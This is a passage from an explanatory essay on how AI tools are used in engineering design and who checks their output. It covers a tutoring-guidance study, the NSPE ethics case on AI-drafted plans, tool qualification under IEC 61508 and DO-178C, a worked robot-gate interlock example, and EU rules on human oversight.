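Guidance drawn freely from the conversations worked best in both tests. GPT-4o scored 0.25 points higher with it than with the interview guidance, and the novices scored 0.52 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices using the conversation guidance scored slightly higher than the experts, but the uncertainty is too large to show that the two groups were equally good.

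The title still overstates the result. Most of the conversation guidance's advantage was in tone, and neither test found a significant difference in usefulness between it and the interview guidance. The second of the eight steps in the conversation guidance was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the novices who read this guidance opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent of those whose guidance GPT-4o had written without conversations. That is sensible advice, but a training course could easily have included it. The interview guidance was also a weak comparison, because it lists ten or so strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, without explaining when to use each.

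There is some reason to doubt the scores. They put GPT-4o with no guidance within 0.05 points of the expert teachers, although it gave the answer away in the example Cho and colleagues chose to show. It seems more likely that the scoring missed part of what the teachers do well than that GPT-4o was already as good as they were. The eight human tutors' ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether any pupil learned more.

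Cho and colleagues checked several other explanations. The results were similar when a different model did the scoring, and when the model searched all 420 training conversations instead of reading 320 in its prompt. Guidance based on only one to three conversations gave unstable results, which suggests that the model was learning from the examples. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the guidance it extracted.

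When the team repeated the first test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, however, guidance written without any conversations did about as well as guidance drawn from them. Advice on correcting pupils kindly is common on the web, so these models may have already learned it. The method would help more with subjects the web barely covers, such as Ford's design reviews, but the team did not test it there.

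### What the records would leave out

Suppose Ford recorded 200 reviews in which veterans moved a hose. A model might find that the hoses usually ended up further from brackets and infer a rule that no veteran had stated. The main appeal of this method is that the experts only have to do their normal work. But the veterans may have moved some of the hoses so that a mechanic could reach a bolt, and the drawings would look much the same. The model would need the veterans' reasons, or later failure data, to distinguish those moves from ones meant to keep a hose away from a bracket.

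Records also preserve experts' habits. The models trained on AstraZeneca's notebooks seemed to learn which ingredients its chemists preferred, which were not necessarily the best ones. A model that learns from a reviewer who never checks the underside of a car will skip it too. Records of failed designs help with this problem if the company keeps them and connects each failure to the decision that caused it.

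Some useful patterns have never been known to any expert. In Ford's *I’m the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026), Poon describes a tool that compares the measurements from each engine test with thousands of earlier ones and flags small deviations. Engineers find it very hard to spot one slightly unusual trace among hundreds. The model learns from these measurements, and engineers work out what caused the deviation and correct it.

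I expect the methods to work best together. A team could extract draft rules from past reviews, show each one to a veteran next to a drawing that breaks it, and ask when the rule would be wrong. The veterans should also keep some faulty designs from the model to test whether it has learned anything.

### Where the next experts come from

All these methods need experts, who start as juniors. If companies use AI for the routine work that juniors used to do, they may save money for years before they notice that nobody is ready to replace the veterans. Yoshioka has the same worry about chip designers. Ford's case makes the worry more plausible, because Poon valued the veterans for having been through "many product cycles", and a company can't quickly give a new graduate that experience. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in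 the United States.

Ford's actions are more encouraging than that prediction. The company assigned the veterans to work alongside newer staff and promoted some specialists from within, so it was still producing its own experts. Rosenholtz suspects the veterans are only there to train their replacements, but Ford's statement does not describe the jobs as temporary. Ford has not said how many junior engineers it hires, so its case can't show whether the supply of future experts is growing or shrinking.

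The tutoring study gives some reason to hope that AI could speed up training, because novices improved after reading a single page of guidance. But they replied to only five mistakes, right after reading it, and nobody tested them again later. They may have learned to follow the guidance without learning to notice when it doesn't apply, and a reviewer needs to notice that more than to follow guidance.

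Ford could use its weekly reviews to teach that skill. Junior engineers could mark the faults they expect on each drawing before the veterans or the AI tools comment, and then hear why they were wrong. This would take perhaps half an hour a week. It would also give Ford a written record of the faults juniors miss and veterans catch, which is the kind of data its tools lacked.

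## Who must check: an engineering ethics ruling and the law

Ford decided for itself who reviews its designs. For a bridge, a water system or an aircraft, the law and professional rules also help determine who does. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who put a personal seal on plans to show they take responsibility for them. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so car and chip designers often don't need a licence. But the licensing rules are still a useful guide to what someone responsible for a design is supposed to do.

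### The engineer whose mentor had retired

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on anonymous cases. These opinions are guidance and have no legal force. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced five new opinions in September 2025, including Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a chemical that pollutes groundwater and prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater equipment at a site, both for the same client. The report included an analysis of measurements from the site, which Engineer A had observed for over a year. Engineer A was a strong engineer but a less confident writer, and had relied on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts. Engineer B had just retired.

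Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report. Engineer A also used a new AI drafting tool for the plans. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, and then sealed it as a draft. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review. They had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

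The Board considered whether Engineer A had acted ethically in using AI for the report and in using it for the plans, and whether Engineer A should have told the client.

The Board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the text properly, but had uploaded private information without asking the client's permission and had not cited technical sources. The Board treated the upload as equivalent to publishing the information because the software was open-source. That reasoning is shaky, since an engineer can run open-source software on a private computer and send nothing to anyone. The Board's objection to the upload makes sense if the program was a public online service.

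The Board saw nothing wrong with using an AI tool to prepare the plans. It faulted the engineer for sealing and delivering them without having been in "responsible charge" of the work. The Board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

The opinion contradicts itself on disclosure. According to its discussion, AI had shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit warranted disclosure. But its conclusion is that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, with only the advice that engineers consider doing so. Telling the client takes one sentence, so there seems little reason to rely on the conclusion to avoid it.

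Nothing in the case suggests that the plans failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Local regulations, which anybody can read, required the missing safety features. A checklist would probably have caught the omissions, and Engineer B might have too. The Board did not consider Engineer A incompetent, but noted that the engineer was working in a compromised way without Engineer B's help.

### What responsible charge means

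NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines the term as taking an active part from conception to completion, and either making the engineering decisions personally or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count. In North Carolina, the engineer must also be able to answer questions about the decisions and must keep the calculations and other records. According to a state training course, NCDOT (2026), engineers bear the burden of proving that they met these requirements.

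Read literally, the definition excludes an engineer who types two prompts, receives a complete design and checks it carefully, even if the design is perfect. The Board compares AI to an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the suggestions and understand the result before accepting it. Yet the Board accepted that Engineer A had control over a report that AI had drafted, mainly because the review was thorough. In a real complaint, it may be hard to prove whether an engineer directed a draft or only reviewed it.

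The definition is hard to apply to the operator of the second encryption-card project, who directed the agents but can't have read most of the hardware code closely. The operator could explain why the team trusted the design, but probably not why a particular line was there. It is unclear whether that would count as responsible charge, and these rules were not written with such a project in mind.

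Professional bodies have mostly extended existing rules to AI. In July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment (ASCE, 2024). The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advises that AI software is a tool and that the board's rules do not directly ban it.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) gives the strictest guidance of these. It says an engineer must be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. This is sensible for a beam, whose sag takes a few minutes to calculate, but the rule would be much harder to meet for the magnesium stent, where the agent set 1,263 values. An engineer could rerun the simulation with ordinary software, but probably could not arrive at the same design independently. If the board enforces the rule strictly, AI can save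 engineers time only on work they could have done without it, which may be what the board intends.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, adopted a national position statement in 2025. Under the statement, engineers are to perform "independent checks" on AI output before using it, document methods and assumptions, and never use AI to work outside their competence. The statement isn't binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, with a note that Idaho had not made it law.

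Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators handling a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether it was used properly and with professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She thinks these questions matter more than whether the engineer used AI. Her slogan is "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". She would have firms start with scheduling and summaries, and use AI on sealed work only once they have learned to supervise it.

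### Software that writes software

These rules give little detail on how to check a program, but safety standards are more specific. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. DO-178C covers software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that programmers use to write and test that software. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises both aviation documents in *AC 20-115D* (2017).

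IEC 61508 sorts tools by the harm their errors can do. UL (2024), a certification company, explains the two classes that matter here. A T2 tool helps with testing, so it can miss an error but cannot put one into the program. A T3 tool produces output that directly or indirectly becomes part of the running program, so it can add errors. The usual example is a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool does what its specification says, or must control its errors some other way, such as by checking its output.

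Aviation has a similar rule. A company must qualify a tool (prove it reliable enough for a particular use) if the tool replaces or shortens a required step and nobody verifies its output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* puts a tool in the first of three categories if its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. According to FAS, an aviation software forum, tools used to build other tools also need qualification, at all but the lowest level, if nobody verifies their output.

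### One generated line, from prompt to gate

Suppose a robot works inside a fenced cell with a gate, and an engineer asks a language model for a routine that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. The engineer receives this line, simplified here, in which `Start` is a switch that stays on until somebody turns it off:

`Run := GateClosed AND Start;`

The model's text will become part of the running program, so by the wording of IEC 61508 the model would be a T3 tool. If the engineer had asked it only for tests, it would be a T2 tool.

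The next step is to look for evidence that the tool is reliable. The maker of the controller may supply some for its own software. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* states that the company's programming application is certified under the relevant clause, so customers need no further justification for using it, though they do need one for any other tool. The certificate therefore covers the compiler but not the AI model, and a certified compiler will still translate an incorrect line of code as written.

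No such evidence exists for the model in this example, so somebody has to verify the line. An engineer might try three tests and compare the result with a version that also requires a new press of a reset button outside the fence:

```
IF NOT (GateClosed AND Start) THEN
    Run := FALSE;
ELSIF ResetPressed THEN      (* on for one scan at each new press *)
    Run := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

| Test | Generated line | Version with reset |
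|---|---|---|
| Open the gate while the robot runs | Robot stops | Robot stops |
| Close the gate with the switch off | Robot stays still | Robot stays still |
| Close the gate with the switch on | Robot starts | Robot waits for the reset |

The third test reveals that if a technician walks in to clear a jam and a colleague shuts the gate, the robot starts with the technician inside. Safety engineers are familiar with this problem, and a good model may well include the reset without being asked. But if the model wrote its own tests from the request, it could easily write only the first two.

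A formal check might not help. It could prove that the robot never runs while the gate is open, but that is true of both versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that proofs and conventional analysis tools are independent of a language model in a way that a second model is not, but that as they take over more of the checking, people are increasingly left to judge whether the specification is right. Here the missing requirement concerns a person standing inside the cell with the gate closed, and the engineer should confirm at the real cell that whoever presses the reset can see all of the cell.

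### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Ordinary code generators can pass qualification. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* discusses the certification credit a company can claim for using a qualified one. Ordinary generators turn precise diagrams into code by fixed rules, so their makers can state what each kind of input should produce and test whether it does.

A request in English has no such rules. "Stop the robot when somebody opens the gate" permits both versions above, so nobody can specify one correct output in advance. Testing the model on many requests gives only statistical evidence. If it wrote 1,000 correct programs in a row, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 0.3 per cent, but only for requests similar to those tested. Even that record, which would be impressive for a programmer, is weak evidence for relying on a tool whose output nobody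 will verify.

The same request can also produce different output. Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the model version and removing random choices, but a slightly different wording could still produce a different program, and making the output repeatable doesn't make its mistakes safer.

New versions also complicate qualification. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a tool's qualification without further work only if the tool's version, requirements, operating environment, qualification level and records all stay the same. If any of these change, the company has to work out which evidence is still valid. AI companies replace their models every few months. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that code generation by such models would need the strictest category of qualification,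 repeated for each version, and calls on regulators to research lighter procedures.

Even much more predictable tools are hard to qualify. ESBMC is a program that searches code for errors mathematically. A survey of it, *ESBMC* (2026), ranks qualification as the most significant of the obstacles it lists. The program's developers would have to document exactly what it is meant to do and where its coverage ends, track every anomaly, and possibly requalify it whenever a release changes what it can do.

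None of this bans language models from safety work. Under the standards, a company can use an unqualified tool if it verifies the output, much as it would verify a programmer's work. AI can therefore save much more time in writing a safety program than in checking it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems themselves. Its Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what those people must be able to do:

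- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

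High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses, which include employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The second covers AI that is a safety component of a product already subject to EU safety laws, or is itself such a product.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience does not normally count.

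### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, covers machines of all kinds. Some of its provisions concern safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers of parts that perform these functions must use a stricter approval procedure, in which an outside body assesses the product. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

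Manufacturers complained that nobody had settled what "self-evolving" means. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less obvious whether one that stopped learning before delivery does. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, trade associations asked for at least two more years before the AI provisions apply. European trade unions objected, and in March 2026 the associations dropped the request from a new version of their paper without explanation.

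The July law also means that machinery no longer comes directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. So for about eighteen months, makers of machines with AI safety functions will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's own AI provisions but not yet the equivalent of the AI Act's Article 14.

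### AI in the machine, or only in the design office

Most of the examples in the earlier sections would fall outside these AI rules, because a model helped to design the product but does not run inside it. Three uses of AI on the same robot cell show the difference:

| Use of AI | Is it in the finished machine? | Do high-risk AI rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a camera and stops the robot when somebody comes close | Yes | Very likely, through the Machinery Regulation |
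| Sorts discs by colour | Yes | Not normally, unless a failure could hurt somebody |
| Writes the gate program for an ordinary controller | No | No |

The gate program still has to be safe, and the manufacturer must meet the ordinary machinery requirements whether a person, a model or both wrote the code. The safety standards above help to show that it has. But Article 14's stop button is for someone overseeing an AI system in use. It would not help the technician in the cell, because the AI finished its work months earlier and the mistake is now in an ordinary program.

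This division seems reasonable. A law that treated every product designed with AI as an AI system would soon cover nearly every product, and inspectors can test a gate without knowing who wrote its program. But the quality of checking then depends on older rules, written when design work was slow enough for engineers to think about a design as they produced it.

### Signing for what nobody could have found

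The main objection to all these rules is that the person who signs can be blamed for an error they had no real chance of finding. Suppose a firm uses AI to produce 60 drawings a day and employs one licensed engineer to seal them. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the engineer has eight minutes per drawing. If a serious fault gets through, the engineer can be punished for sealing the drawing, but the seal did little to protect the public.

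Research on code review makes this worry realistic, since reviewers already face more changes than they can read, and people tend to miss what an AI tool has not pointed out. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act does not deal adequately with how a system's design and setting cause over-reliance. Even an engineer who understands automation bias may rely too much on a tool when there are only eight minutes for the check. Regulators may also struggle to detect over-reliance, because conventional compliance tests are poorly suited to a requirement like "effective" oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

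Engineer A is a poor example of the objection because a proper review would probably have found the faults. But the case of the firm with 60 drawings is plausible, and the rules only partly address it.

The rules cover competence best. NSPE's code and the NCEES statement forbid engineers to work outside their field. Article 26 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules prohibit the worst abuse, a signature from somebody who could not have understood the design, but they don't give a competent engineer more time to check it.

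Responsible charge requires more than reviewing finished drawings, so the engineer with 60 drawings a day has a professional duty to refuse to seal them. That duty helps protect time for review, but an engineer who refuses may lose the job, and none of the guidance described here sets a minimum review time or a maximum workload. The word "support" in Article 26 might include enough time, but this isn't explicit. A firm could test whether its engineers have enough time by planting a few known faults in the drawings and counting how many they catch. If the engineers miss most of them, the managers who set the workload should share the blame for the next real fault the engineers miss.

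Independent tests are the strongest safeguard, because some faults are almost impossible to find by reading. Only a long random test exposed the signature bug in the first encryption card, and careful review before signing would not have found it sooner. The person who signs should therefore also have to make sure that suitable tests exist and that a person, rather than the model, set the criteria for passing them.

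Nobody can test everything this thoroughly, so the effort has to depend on the harm a failure would cause. In aviation, DO-178C already requires more evidence for software whose failure would be more dangerous, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. In the robot cell, a program whose failure would only put a red disc in the wrong box can go into service after a quick trial, but the gate routine should have a second engineer and a morning of tests.

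The objection is much weaker under these conditions, though it remains a good argument against relying on a signature alone. A record of what the person did would be more useful. For the gate, the record could be that an engineer closed it from outside an empty cell with the start switch on, and that the robot did not move until somebody pressed the reset.
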